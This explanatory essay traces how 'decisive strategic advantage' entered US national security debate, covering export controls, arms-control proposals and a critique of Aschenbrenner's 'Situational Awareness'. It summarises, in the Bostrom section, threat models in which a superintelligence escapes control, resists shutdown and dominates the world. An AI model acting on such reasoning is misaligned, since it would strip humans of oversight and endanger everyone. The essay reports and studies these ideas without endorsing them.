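# How "decisive strategic advantage" entered national security debate, 2023 to 2025

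## What did "decisive strategic advantage" mean, and what did security officials seek by 2023?

"Decisive strategic advantage" is a term from the study of risks from artificial intelligence (AI). It means a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let one actor dominate the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and for most of the next decade its users were AI safety researchers and a fairly small circle of their readers, who mostly meant it as a warning. Between 2023 and 2025, essayists, heads of AI companies, a congressional commission and theorists of nuclear deterrence took up the idea and began to treat such a lead as something the United States should win, or at least stop others from winning. American officials had meanwhile spent years trying to stay ahead of China in computing, though they used different words and had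 more limited aims.

Four other terms recur in this debate. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, quotes a definition from Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. That definition describes systems "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where a human mind would otherwise be needed. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. Each generation of systems builds a better one, and the supply of talented people no longer limits the speed of progress. Second-strike capability, a term from nuclear strategy, is a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons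 after absorbing an attack.

### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom asked whether one machine intelligence project might get so far ahead of its competitors that it would have "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for "complete world domination". The project could be a small team in a company, a government programme or a collaboration between several countries, and he spent part of the chapter on how large the successful one would be. He expected that a government would probably try to nationalise a project on its territory if it believed the project was close to success. But the definition doesn't require the holder to be a state, and in the parts of the book that worried readers most, the AI system itself holds the advantage after escaping its makers' control.

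Whether one project gains a decisive strategic advantage depends on how long the takeoff lasts and how far the leading project is ahead of the runner-up. Bostrom used "takeoff" to mean the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If it lasts days or weeks, a project with a lead of a few months will probably finish before any other starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time, and none will get far enough ahead to overwhelm the rest. If it lasts months or a few years, either outcome is possible.

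Some simple arithmetic shows why speed matters so much. Suppose that the capability of AI systems doubles every D months, and that a rival trails the leader by L months. The leader is then ahead by a factor of 2^(L/D). With a six-month lag and a doubling time of two years, the factor is about 1.2, which hardly anyone would notice. With the same six-month lag and a doubling time of one month, it is 64. (These numbers are only an illustration. Nobody has a unit of "capability" that would bear this kind of precision.)

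Under this formula, if the doubling time is constant, the leader's factor is constant too, however long the race goes on. The factor grows only if doublings come faster as the systems improve, or if the follower slows down. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into schools and reports a stronger belief among people who expect a winner, that once AI automates AI research, any gap "could only grow over time" and even a small lead becomes impossible to close. That belief depends on doublings coming faster as the systems improve. It also depends on the leader keeping its methods secret, because a follower who can steal or copy them does not have to repeat the work. Bostrom treated the diffusion of ideas as one of the things that could shrink a lead.

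Bostrom tried to explain how a gap in capability could lead to power over the world by listing skills in which a superintelligence might far exceed people, including hacking, social manipulation, strategic planning and technological research. A system with a large enough edge in these skills could acquire money, followers and weapons. This part of the argument is much more speculative than the part about timing, and it is also where a security analyst would want the most detail.

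Bostrom thought that a project with a decisive strategic advantage might form a "singleton". Amadori and colleagues quote his definition of a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", able to prevent any threat to its supremacy. He did not think that every singleton would be bad. A world government might count as one, and it could solve problems that competing states cannot. He worried about who or what would be in charge. A superintelligence could have almost any final goal, he argued, and almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and resist being switched off. If it also held a decisive strategic advantage, nobody would be able to correct a mistake in its goals. He therefore took seriously the idea that the default outcome of an intelligence explosion is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss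 of humanity's prospects. He also worried that projects in a race would skimp on safety, and he favoured collaboration between them.

An actor can hold a decisive strategic advantage without using it. Bostrom considered the case of the United States, which was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 but did not use its monopoly to conquer the Soviet Union. Human organisations hesitate because their members disagree, are unsure of success, or find the loss of life intolerable. An AI system might not hesitate for these reasons. Readers of the book have disagreed about whether the monopoly was a decisive strategic advantage. Some thought that an early American attack, followed by rapid production of more bombs, could have ended in world domination. Others replied that the Soviet Union had just lost a huge part of its territory and army to Germany and had recovered. Discussion of the chapter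 took place largely outside defence circles, in places like the web forum LessWrong, where Katja Grace (2014) devoted a reading group session to it in *Superintelligence 7*.

### A lead, a military advantage and world domination

Bostrom's standard is very high. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a website for the effective altruism movement, adds that the advantage depends on the holder's situation, so a technology good enough to dominate the world of the year 1000 might achieve little today. It also says that domination may be much harder than destruction. An actor that could wreck civilisation but would perish along with it does not have a decisive strategic advantage in this sense.

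Much of the later debate conflates three claims that need different evidence. The table compares them with the position of the United States in 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis.

| Claim | What it asserts | True of the United States in 1962? |
|---|---|---|
| Technological lead | One actor has better technology than its rivals, or has it sooner | Yes |
| Decisive military advantage | One state could defeat any rival, including a nuclear-armed one, without suffering unacceptable losses | No |
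| Decisive strategic advantage | One actor could dominate the world | No |

Under President Kennedy, the United States had nuclear superiority over the Soviet Union, with more warheads and better means of delivering them. According to *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023), American intelligence estimated that even if Kennedy launched a successful first strike, the Soviet response might kill 62 million Americans, roughly a third of the population. Even if that estimate was ten times too high, winning would still have meant about six million American deaths.

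Second-strike capability separates the first two rows of the table. An attacker has to destroy nearly every weapon that could be used to retaliate, because even a few survivors would be enough to make victory unbearable. Both superpowers worked to preserve this capability by spreading their weapons over submarines, bombers and land-based missiles, so that an enemy who learned to defeat one of these would still face the others. Even a long lead in AI is little evidence of a decisive military advantage without an explanation of how the leading country would use it to counter submarines.

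The second and third rows also describe different things. A state that could defeat any single rival might still be unable to govern what it had conquered or to stop new rivals from arising. And Bostrom's winner might never fight a war, but get its way through persuasion or by outgrowing everyone else's economy.

By 2025 these distinctions had blurred in common use. Amadori and colleagues first define decisive strategic advantage as enough superiority to dominate the rest of the world militarily and economically. A few pages later they use the term for the point at which the leading superpower can "cheaply and quickly neutralize any adversaries", which is closer to a decisive military advantage. The holder of the advantage has also changed, from a project to a superpower. They were describing what others believed, and did so fairly. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), one of their main sources,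 Leopold Aschenbrenner moves, for example, from a lead of months to a military edge that he expected to hold even against nuclear deterrents.

### What American officials asked for

Official language before 2024 was almost entirely about the first row. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. NSCAI's 2021 *Final Report* repeatedly described AI as a contest. The commissioners wanted the country to "win the AI era". They warned that China could overtake the United States as the world leader in AI within a decade, and they wanted non-defence spending on AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026. Near the end of the executive summary, they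 wrote that advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages".

The commission meant much less by that last phrase than an intelligence explosion, which is how a reader of Bostrom could take it. In its summary, the commission did not argue that a front-runner becomes impossible to catch. The lead it quantified was limited. It said the United States should "stay at least two generations ahead of China" in the most advanced microelectronics. A generation here is a step in chip manufacturing, and new generations have tended to arrive every two or three years, so the commission was asking for a lead of perhaps four to six years in a component on which AI depends.

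Even this proposal partly formalised what officials already did. According to a Reuters report in The Financial Express, *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*, regulators had a longstanding practice of limiting China's chip industry to two generations behind. The commission wanted both to speed up American progress and to slow China's. NSCAI's *Chapter 14*, on technology protection, argued that export controls which slow competitors can sustain existing American defence advantages "over long periods of time". The commission wanted the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to adopt a presumption against licensing exports to China of advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuits onto chips. It hoped to keep competitors from AI capabilities that would give them "strategic or military advantages". The wording is close to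 Bostrom's, but "advantages" here has its ordinary meaning in defence writing, something one can have more or less of.

People at NSCAI already knew about AGI. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in Context* listed more general AI as one of five research frontiers, alongside topics such as edge computing, and observed that AI so far had shown "narrow and deep competencies". Maykish, Bajraktari and colleagues (2024) later wrote in *AGI Will Arrive in Three Ways* that many on their team had been tracking AGI since their early days with the commission. But the headline recommendations of 2021 did not rest on AGI. The commissioners also assumed that rivals would remain armed and dangerous when they urged Washington to seek Russian and Chinese commitments that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to find venues for discussing AI and crisis stability with competitors.

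Eighteen months later, on 16 September 2022, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, dropped the upper limit on the lead. He was speaking at a summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Schmidt had founded to carry on the commission's work. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said the government had previously used a "sliding scale" under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead, but that this no longer suited the times. For "certain technologies, such as advanced logic and memory chips", he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

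People often quote that last sentence, usually without its first half. Sullivan was talking about export controls and technologies that underlie many others, and he named chips. AI appears elsewhere in the speech as one of several computing technologies, a group he listed alongside biotechnology and clean energy. He set no ceiling on the lead, which was new, and he did not say what it would allow the United States to do to anybody. He did go beyond staying ahead in one respect, saying that sanctions had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment and that controls of this kind could over time degrade an adversary's battlefield capabilities. He also remarked that the $52 billion in the CHIPS Act, a law to subsidise American chip manufacturing, exceeded the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project. He was comparing spending, and nobody was then proposing to build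 superintelligence in a government programme modelled on the wartime project.

Three weeks afterwards the Commerce Department acted. The new rules of 7 October 2022 restricted China's access to advanced computing chips, to items for its supercomputers and to the equipment for making advanced chips itself. Chinese-owned factories faced a "presumption of denial" for licences if they made any of the following:

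- logic chips with non-planar transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below
- DRAM memory chips at 18 nanometres half-pitch or less
- NAND flash memory with 128 layers or more

The rules called for case-by-case decisions on plants in China owned by multinational companies. They also required Americans to obtain a licence before supporting advanced chip production at certain Chinese facilities. The rules took effect in stages between 7 and 21 October.

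These fixed thresholds fit Sullivan's sentence better than the old sliding scale, under which the limit on what China could buy rose as American technology improved. With a fixed limit, the gap widens with every new generation of chips unless officials change the limit.

In the press release for the rules, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security said that China used these chips to speed up military decisions, commit human rights abuses and build advanced military systems, including weapons of mass destruction. It also cited China's ambition to become a world leader in AI by 2030, but did not mention AGI or maximising a lead. The bureau linked the controls to maximising a lead six days later at a public briefing, where it explained them as part of a new approach and quoted Sullivan's phrase,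 according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022).

A third rationale became public the following spring, when The Japan Times (2023) reported that the Pentagon and the National Security Council had a "second agenda" behind the controls, arms control. If the Chinese military could not get the chips, its work on AI weapons might slow down, and the White House and the rest of the world would have time to agree on some rules. This is a newspaper's account of official thinking, published seven months after the event, and the bureau's own release does not include this rationale. If the account is right, at least some officials valued the lead for the time it would give them to set rules for sensors, missiles and cyberweapons, a far more modest aim than supremacy over everyone else.

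### Two vocabularies in 2023

On 30 May 2023 AI researchers and executives made their best-known public statement about the dangers of AI. They signed a single sentence, published by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies. The statement doesn't mention countries or competition between them, and it refers to nuclear war only as a comparison for the severity of the risk.

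In a *Foreign Affairs* article in October 2023, Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, drew on nuclear history for lessons in how enemies manage a dangerous technology. They wanted Biden and Xi Jinping to meet, perhaps within weeks, and talk privately about AI arms control. This was a change of mind for Kissinger. In a talk at MIT in early 2019, as reported in MIT Technology Review's *AI arms control may not be possible, warns Henry Kissinger* (2019), he had doubted that AI weapons could be controlled in the way nuclear ones had been, because secrecy was too useful: "the other side's ignorance is one of your best weapons".

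They argued that action was urgent because only the United States and China could train the most sophisticated systems, and this would not last. They acknowledged that the nuclear analogy fits badly: companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments led the development of the bomb; inspectors cannot count algorithms as they can missiles; and AI moves too fast for negotiations that take decades. They dismissed Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to abolish AI, because they thought such plans repeated nuclear-age proposals that had failed by asking leading states to give up sovereignty. The clearest precedent was the United States' 1946 offer to hand its atomic weapons to a United Nations authority, which the Soviet Union rejected.

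Kissinger and Allison used the words "decisive advantage" once in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, to describe what Washington and Moscow had hoped to gain from each leap in nuclear technology in the early decades of the race. Neither side gained it, and both ended up in a state of mutual vulnerability that they tried and failed to escape. The rest of the article is about living with that vulnerability. Bostrom worried that superintelligence might actually give someone a decisive advantage.

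The two conversations overlapped in places. Kissinger and Allison reported that some experts expected machines to begin setting their own objectives within five years, which safety researchers also feared. They also asked whether AI could erode the nuclear deterrents that hold up the present order. A decisive military advantage depends on the answer, but they said no one could give one with confidence, and they did not pursue the question. They did not use the terms AGI or superintelligence in the article, or suggest that a lead of a few months might settle the contest.

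Existing policy posed a more immediate difficulty for their proposal. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war*, a commentary from an Australian security think tank, said it seemed unlikely that Washington could persuade Beijing to help build a non-proliferation system while running a counter-proliferation system aimed at China in particular. The United States would have been asking China for restraint in a technology while withholding the chips needed to develop it.

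## How does "Situational Awareness" argue for a United States superintelligence project?

In June 2024, eight months after Kissinger and Allison urged talks with Beijing, Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays arguing that the United States should win the race to superintelligence first and negotiate afterwards. He had worked on OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which studied how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI fired him that April, saying he had leaked internal information. He said he had only asked three outside researchers to comment on a planning document about safety, and that he was really fired for writing a memo about OpenAI's weak security. OpenAI denies that the memo was the reason. Alongside the essays, he launched a hedge fund based on the same forecasts, which managed more than $1.5 billion by October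 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

Aschenbrenner combined the AI safety writers' idea of an intelligence explosion with the security officials' idea of a contest with China. He concluded that the American government would end up running the effort to build superintelligence.

### The argument in seven steps

1. By about the end of 2027, AI systems will be able to do the work of AI researchers.
2. Companies will run the equivalent of 100 million of these researchers, who will squeeze a decade of progress in AI algorithms into a year or less. The result is superintelligence.
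3. Superintelligence will then do the same for weapons research, so that decades of military progress happen in a few years.
4. A country that gets there a year or two before its rivals, or perhaps only months before, will have complete dominance over them, even if they have nuclear weapons.
5. China can compete, by building more power stations and data centres than the United States and by stealing American algorithms.
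6. A treaty would not hold, so the United States and its allies need a healthy lead, meaning one long enough to spend part of it on safety.
7. Private companies cannot protect or manage superintelligence, so by 2027 or 2028 there will be a government project to build it.

Each step depends on most of the ones above it, but a reader can accept the early ones and still reject the government project.

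### Automated research and the intelligence explosion

Aschenbrenner argues in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* that AI only has to automate AI research, not the whole economy, to set off an intelligence explosion. People do that research entirely on computers, by reading papers, thinking of ideas, running experiments and interpreting the results. Work that needs robots or biology laboratories can be automated later.

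He gets the number of automated researchers from a calculation in a footnote. He expects AI companies to have tens of millions of chips by 2027, counted in units of Nvidia's A100, at a cost of about a dollar per chip per hour. A dollar then bought about 33,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. He supposes that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. Taking "tens of millions" as 30 million, the sum is:

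- 30 million chips × 33,000 tokens per chip-hour ≈ 1 trillion tokens an hour
- 1 trillion ÷ 6,000 ≈ 170 million people's worth of thinking

He rounds this to 200 million and sets half the chips aside for experiments, which leaves 100 million. He also expects that a company could instead run a million copies at about 100 times human speed. His figure of 100 tokens a minute is a guess based on how fast people talk to themselves, as he more or less admits, and it assumes that a token from the machine is as useful as a token of a good researcher's thought. He says the exact numbers don't matter much, which is fair for his purpose. Even if his estimate is 100 times too high, a company would still have a million researchers instead of a few hundred.

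Aschenbrenner thinks automated researchers could make ten years of algorithmic progress in one year. He says better algorithms have been cutting the computing power needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, each year. Ten years at that rate would add up to five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000. He compares this with the improvement from GPT-2, which he likens to a preschooler, to GPT-4, which he likens to a smart high-school student. His estimate assumes that about a million times the research effort would produce ten times the usual pace, and he considers it conservative.

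Aschenbrenner answers the objections at length. The most important one is that researchers need computing power for experiments, and automating the researchers does not provide more of it. His friend James Bradbury pointed out that tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning but contribute little to the leading models, which he attributed to a lack of chips. Aschenbrenner replies that most of the academics were working on the wrong problems and did not know the companies' unpublished methods, and that automated researchers would waste far fewer experiments on bugs and bad guesses.

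Another objection is that ideas get harder to find. Aschenbrenner's test is whether each tenfold improvement in algorithms makes the next one less than ten times harder. If so, progress feeds itself, because algorithms that are ten times more efficient let the same chips run about ten times as many automated researchers. He estimates that algorithms improved about a hundredfold in four years while the research staff of a leading company grew perhaps tenfold, which passes the test easily. But this estimate attributes all the progress to the larger staff. Aschenbrenner himself says that the companies' computing power was growing about as fast as their algorithms were improving. Some of the progress must have come from the extra experiments this allowed, and automated researchers would be short of computing power for experiments.

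"Situational Awareness" includes a slower scenario, in which AI systems speed up research by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027 and, a year later, by at least three times. Superintelligence then arrives in 2028 or 2029, after research has reached ten times its normal pace.

### What the Gulf War comparison can show

*Situational Awareness* argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive militarily as the technological lead that the United States and its coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and the coalition had no real advantage in troops or tanks. The Iraqis had also had plenty of time to dig in, which would normally require attackers to outnumber defenders by three or even five to one. Yet the ground war lasted 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, 292 coalition soldiers and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died,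 and the coalition lost 31 tanks while destroying over 3,000. He attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technology such as guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, sensors and tank sights.

The Gulf War is good evidence that better equipment can matter much more than numbers in a conventional battle, even when the equipment isn't extraordinary. But it was a single campaign in open desert after more than five weeks of bombing, so the same may not hold in other conventional wars.

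The coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in the Gulf War was in weapons it had already built and trained with. The lead of one to three years that Aschenbrenner describes is in AI, so the comparison depends on how much military progress each year of that lead is worth. He expects a century of military progress in less than a decade, a little over ten times the normal pace. At ten times the normal pace, a one-year lead is worth ten years of ordinary progress and a two-year lead is worth twenty. By his numbers, then, it would take a lead of two or three years to open a gap like the one in the Gulf, and only if factories could build new weapons as fast as laboratories designed them. He expects robots to do the manufacturing but concedes that robotics could cause a few years of delay. If robot factories arrived three years after superintelligence, a rival two years behind would already have had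 superintelligence for a year.

Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, so Aschenbrenner argues separately that the advantage would hold even against a nuclear power. Better sensors might find the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones might sabotage missiles in their silos, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. To show what missile defence can do, he cites Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which the defenders reportedly stopped 99 per cent. At that rate, three of 300 nuclear warheads would get through. He gives almost none of the large body of evidence on whether anyone could find and destroy a modern nuclear force, and he describes no system in enough detail for an engineer to check.

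The Gulf War also shows that a military victory can fall far short of domination. The coalition stopped before Baghdad, and Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq for another twelve years. Aschenbrenner's example of conquest is Hernán Cortés, who took the Aztec empire with about 500 Spaniards. But Cortés also had many thousands of indigenous allies, and smallpox had weakened the Aztecs.

Aschenbrenner uses the phrase "decisive military advantage". He means that the leader could destroy a rival's military power "without taking significant casualties", which is the narrower of two claims that the later debate conflated. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique posted on the EA Forum, puts "decisive strategic advantage" in quotation marks as if it were his term, but he doesn't use it in the chapters that make this argument. The mistake is understandable, because he also writes of "complete dominance" and thinks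 that whoever controls superintelligence could probably overthrow the United States government, which is much closer to what Bostrom described.

"Situational Awareness" also describes a scenario in which a lead of a few months is enough. If the intelligence explosion is very fast, the first superintelligent systems might shut down an enemy's forces by hacking, or threaten its leaders with small swarms of drones, before anyone has built a robot factory. The outcome would then depend heavily on how well armed forces can defend their networks against an attacker nobody has yet seen.

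### China's route back into the race

Aschenbrenner argued that China could still compete despite export controls, though many people in the AI industry thought otherwise in mid-2024. Chinese companies could already make 7-nanometre chips, the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and he estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B offered two to three times less performance per dollar than an equivalent Nvidia chip. He did not think this would stop a determined government, because manufacturing the logic chip accounts for under 5 per cent of the price of an Nvidia processor, and processors account for only 50 to 60 per cent of the cost of a data centre. Even a large increase in manufacturing costs would therefore raise the total cost only modestly. He admitted that outsiders did not know how many such chips China could produce.

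Aschenbrenner expected electricity to be a tighter limit than chips. The largest training cluster he foresaw would cost a trillion dollars and need about 100 gigawatts. Over the previous decade, China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total, while American capacity stayed almost flat.

The American advantage was in algorithms, and Aschenbrenner guessed that within a few years it might be worth as much as having a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. But he considered security at the AI companies so poor that China could steal the algorithms. The essential methods could be explained in a one-hour phone call, he wrote, and Chinese engineers were already skilled enough to use them. Worse, spies could copy the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A country that stole the weights of an automated researcher could start its own intelligence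 explosion without training a model itself.

This part of the argument has held up better than the part about robot drones because it relies on much less speculation. It also limits how much of an advantage Aschenbrenner can claim a lead would give. Bostrom had listed the spread of ideas among the things that shrink an advantage, and Aschenbrenner in effect says that American companies were about to give their advantage away. He expected key breakthroughs to leak within 12 to 24 months, so his most urgent recommendation was to lock down the laboratories.

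Aschenbrenner thinks it matters who wins because superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might refuse to obey. Robotic forces programmed for obedience and AI systems watching every citizen would remove that check. He says he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party would do with such power and does not want to risk finding out.

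### Why two years and two months are so different

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a healthy lead because he worried about both safety and China. He expected that developers would eventually no longer understand the systems they were building, and might need to stop or slow down in the middle of the intelligence explosion. In his example of a six-month delay, a two-year lead would leave the United States still 18 months ahead, but a two-month lead would leave it four months behind. Because he also believed that a few months might decide the outcome, he expected that a government with a two-month lead would not stop. Both sides would then rush to build machines far smarter than people and hope that it turned out well.

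He calls this "cashing in" part of the lead. The United States could also use its lead to move computing power from making systems more capable to alignment research, the study of how to make them do what their developers intend. In both cases the lead is useful because it lets the leader give something up. His position is therefore quite different from that of someone who wants the largest possible lead for its own sake, though both would recommend much the same thing until it was time to slow down.

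Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty with China, under which both sides would go slowly, "fanciful". He argues this mostly in a footnote, by comparing arms reduction with total nuclear disarmament. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals but each kept thousands of warheads. Those agreements were stable because a side that cheated and built a few hundred more would have gained very little, since the other could still have destroyed it. An agreement to have no nuclear weapons would be unstable, because the first country to build a handful in secret would have everyone else at its mercy. He thinks an agreement on superintelligence would be unstable for the same reason. If a lead of months is decisive, a country could win with a secret crash programme of a few months, so each side will race because it expects the other to.

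This follows if two premises are right. The first is that a lead of a few months would be decisive, which is the most extreme version of his military argument. The second is that a country could run a crash programme without others noticing in time. His own forecast counts against the second premise, because he expects the decisive training run to need a trillion-dollar cluster with the power supply of a large country, which would be hard to hide. *Against Aschenbrenner* makes this point and adds that such an expensive race ought to be easier to call off, since states would only have to withhold the money. Aschenbrenner might reply that stolen weights and better algorithms could let a country cheat with much less, which would be a reasonable worry given his account of security.

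"Situational Awareness" proposes an eventual deal with China. Once the United States is clearly going to win the race to superintelligence, it would offer China and other countries non-interference in their affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits. In return, they would agree to safety rules and promise not to build superintelligence themselves. The model is the bargain over civilian nuclear power, in which countries got help with reactors and gave up nuclear weapons. But the nuclear powers that made that bargain could still deter one another, whereas the United States would be making promises to countries that could no longer resist it. Apart from the influence of allies inside the coalition, the paper suggests nothing that would make the United States keep those promises.

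In another footnote, "Situational Awareness" notes that a country about to lose the race to superintelligence would have a strong reason to attack the leader's data centres while it still could. Deterrence theorists later based a proposal on the same idea.

### The Project

In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts how the government would become involved. He expects the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, after a frightening demonstration of AI's abilities or the discovery of Chinese spies in the laboratories. The leading companies would then merge their efforts, more or less voluntarily. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. The intelligence explosion would begin in 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence would arrive by 2030.

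"Situational Awareness" suggests that the government could work with AI companies without taking them over, much as the Department of Defense works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The project might be a joint venture between AI laboratories, cloud providers and the government. Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO members would join an inner alliance modelled on the secret Quebec Agreement, under which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb.

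The forecast relies on two precedents. In late February 2020 hardly anyone in power took Covid seriously, but a few weeks later the country had shut down and Congress was spending more than a tenth of GDP. The atomic bomb project took longer to get going. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi then got only $6,000 for his research, and the full programme did not start until December 1941. In both cases the government was slow and clumsy at first, then acted on an enormous scale. Because it did act in both, these cases don't show how often it fails to.

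Much of the chapter reads as advice to the government, although Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive", a prediction of what will happen whether anyone likes it or not. One heading calls The Project "the only way", and he describes it as "the only sane one" of the available options. He writes repeatedly that "we will need the government" to keep out spies, decide when to delay a training run for safety, and hold together an alliance of democracies. If the project is going to happen anyway, he says, "earlier seems better". The previous chapter declares that the United States "must win". He does sound reluctant, and says he is not confident that a government project would be competent.

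*Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, a sympathetic 2025 essay in The New Atlantis, says Aschenbrenner "both calls for and expects" a Manhattan Project for AGI. It describes Stargate, the plan by OpenAI, Oracle and two other firms to invest $500 billion over four years, as a step in that direction. The spending is comparable with that of the Manhattan Project, which at its peak cost 0.4 per cent of American GDP, equivalent to about $100 billion a year today. But Stargate is a private investment, although President Trump announced it, and it has no chain of command running to the president. Aschenbrenner made that chain of command a large part of his case for a government project.

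"Situational Awareness" treats it as obvious that no chief executive should control something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. It argues that elected governments have constitutions, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders, and that these checks have worked for a long time. This is hard to reconcile with what it says about dictators. If obedient machines remove the risk that soldiers will refuse an order in Beijing, they also do so in Washington. The paper calls for Senate confirmation of the project's senior officials, which would help a little.

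### Who read it in Washington?

Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* listed ten takeaways from the essay less than three weeks after its publication. It called the essay a useful synthesis of what people in Silicon Valley were saying to each other, and warned that its author was an investor with a minority view of AGI. Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, praised the essay on social media. *Fortune* reports that policymakers and national security officials eagerly passed it around and that Aschenbrenner now has private discussions with policymakers, but it doesn't name any of these people.

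The best documented case of Aschenbrenner's essay being taken up is *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a 62-page report for national security readers on what a national superintelligence project would have to protect itself against. Its first footnotes include links to the essay, Ivanka Trump's post and the 2024 annual report of a congressional commission on China. The report raises several of the same concerns as the essay, especially about Chinese penetration, and adds that a project built from existing components could carry Chinese sabotage into its own data centres. This shows that people working on the question had read Aschenbrenner, but not that an official changed a decision because of him.

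A congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AI five months after the essay appeared, but the timing alone does not prove that the essay influenced the recommendation. An AI governance expert told Fortune that Aschenbrenner had taken what was already common wisdom inside the leading laboratories and packaged it very well. If so, an official with the same ideas in 2025 could have got them from him or from many people at the companies. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had worked with him at OpenAI, thought when he first read the essay that some general would pick it up and decide that it required action. He later worried that people in Washington who just wanted to speed up AI would use it, whatever its author believed.

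The effect of "Situational Awareness" on AI safety researchers is easier to establish, because they talked about it. Some agreed with most of the forecasts and were glad that somebody had made them vivid. Others felt betrayed because Aschenbrenner had come from their own circles and, they thought, had turned their arguments for caution into a pitch to investors. One former OpenAI researcher told *Fortune* that many people agreed with his arguments but disapproved of his stoking a race with China.

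### Is AGI by 2027 plausible?

In *AI Timelines and National Security*, an article for the national security site Lawfare, Trent Kannegieter (2024) disputed Aschenbrenner's timetable. Kannegieter, who worked at an agricultural robotics company and was about to start law school, said Aschenbrenner made four "leaps of faith" by assuming that GPT-4 was as capable as a bright high-school student, that language models can reason, that companies would not run out of good training data, and that someone would stop the models from making things up. He offered evidence against each assumption. Models that had learned "A is B" often could not work out that B is A. GPT-4 never got above 10 per cent accuracy in arithmetic once the numbers reached five digits. On ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles, the best model scored 43 per cent, while people averaged 84 per cent. He also noted that *Situational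 Awareness* uses the word "hallucination", the usual term for a model's inventions, once in 165 pages.

These were fair criticisms of the models of mid-2024, but they are a poor guide to current ones, and the ARC puzzles he cited are no longer much of an obstacle. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked the essay's predictions against events up to 21 May 2026. Most of those he examined on technology and infrastructure had come true, gained support or were on course. This is one blogger's assessment, and the largest predictions, including superintelligence, were not yet due. Still, events since 2024 have counted against dismissing the essay because its trend lines seemed silly.

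Kannegieter also argues that, however good the models were, leaders who believe a struggle for national survival will be over in three years can justify nearly anything, from nationalising companies to shutting out foreign researchers. He mentions the domino theory, the belief that one country's fall to communism would bring down its neighbours, which helped take the United States into Vietnam. Even if AGI came a decade later than Aschenbrenner expected, he points out, it would still arrive much sooner than most surveyed researchers thought, and there would be ten years for safety research and for building trust between governments. Being wrong about the date would therefore do serious harm, and drastic measures would do more harm than cautious ones. Better security at the laboratories, for example, would be worth having on either timetable.

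### A forecast that could help itself come true

*Against Aschenbrenner* objects to the word "descriptive" and calls the essay "performative", meaning that by describing AI as a struggle between nations it makes such a struggle more likely. The idea comes from securitisation theory, a school of international relations concerned with how an issue becomes a matter of security. In this theory, someone with authority has to present a danger as a threat to survival, and an audience has to accept that. The number of people the danger kills does not automatically make it a security matter. Once the audience accepts the threat, measures that would have been unthinkable become normal.

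The critic relies on a 2023 doctoral thesis by Nathan Sears, who studied how great powers dealt with ten dangers to all humanity, including atomic weapons, biological weapons, the ozone hole and climate change. Sears found that states tended to fail when they came to see the problem as a matter of national survival, and did better when they saw it as a common threat. By the critic's count, Aschenbrenner mentions national security 31 times and humanity six times.

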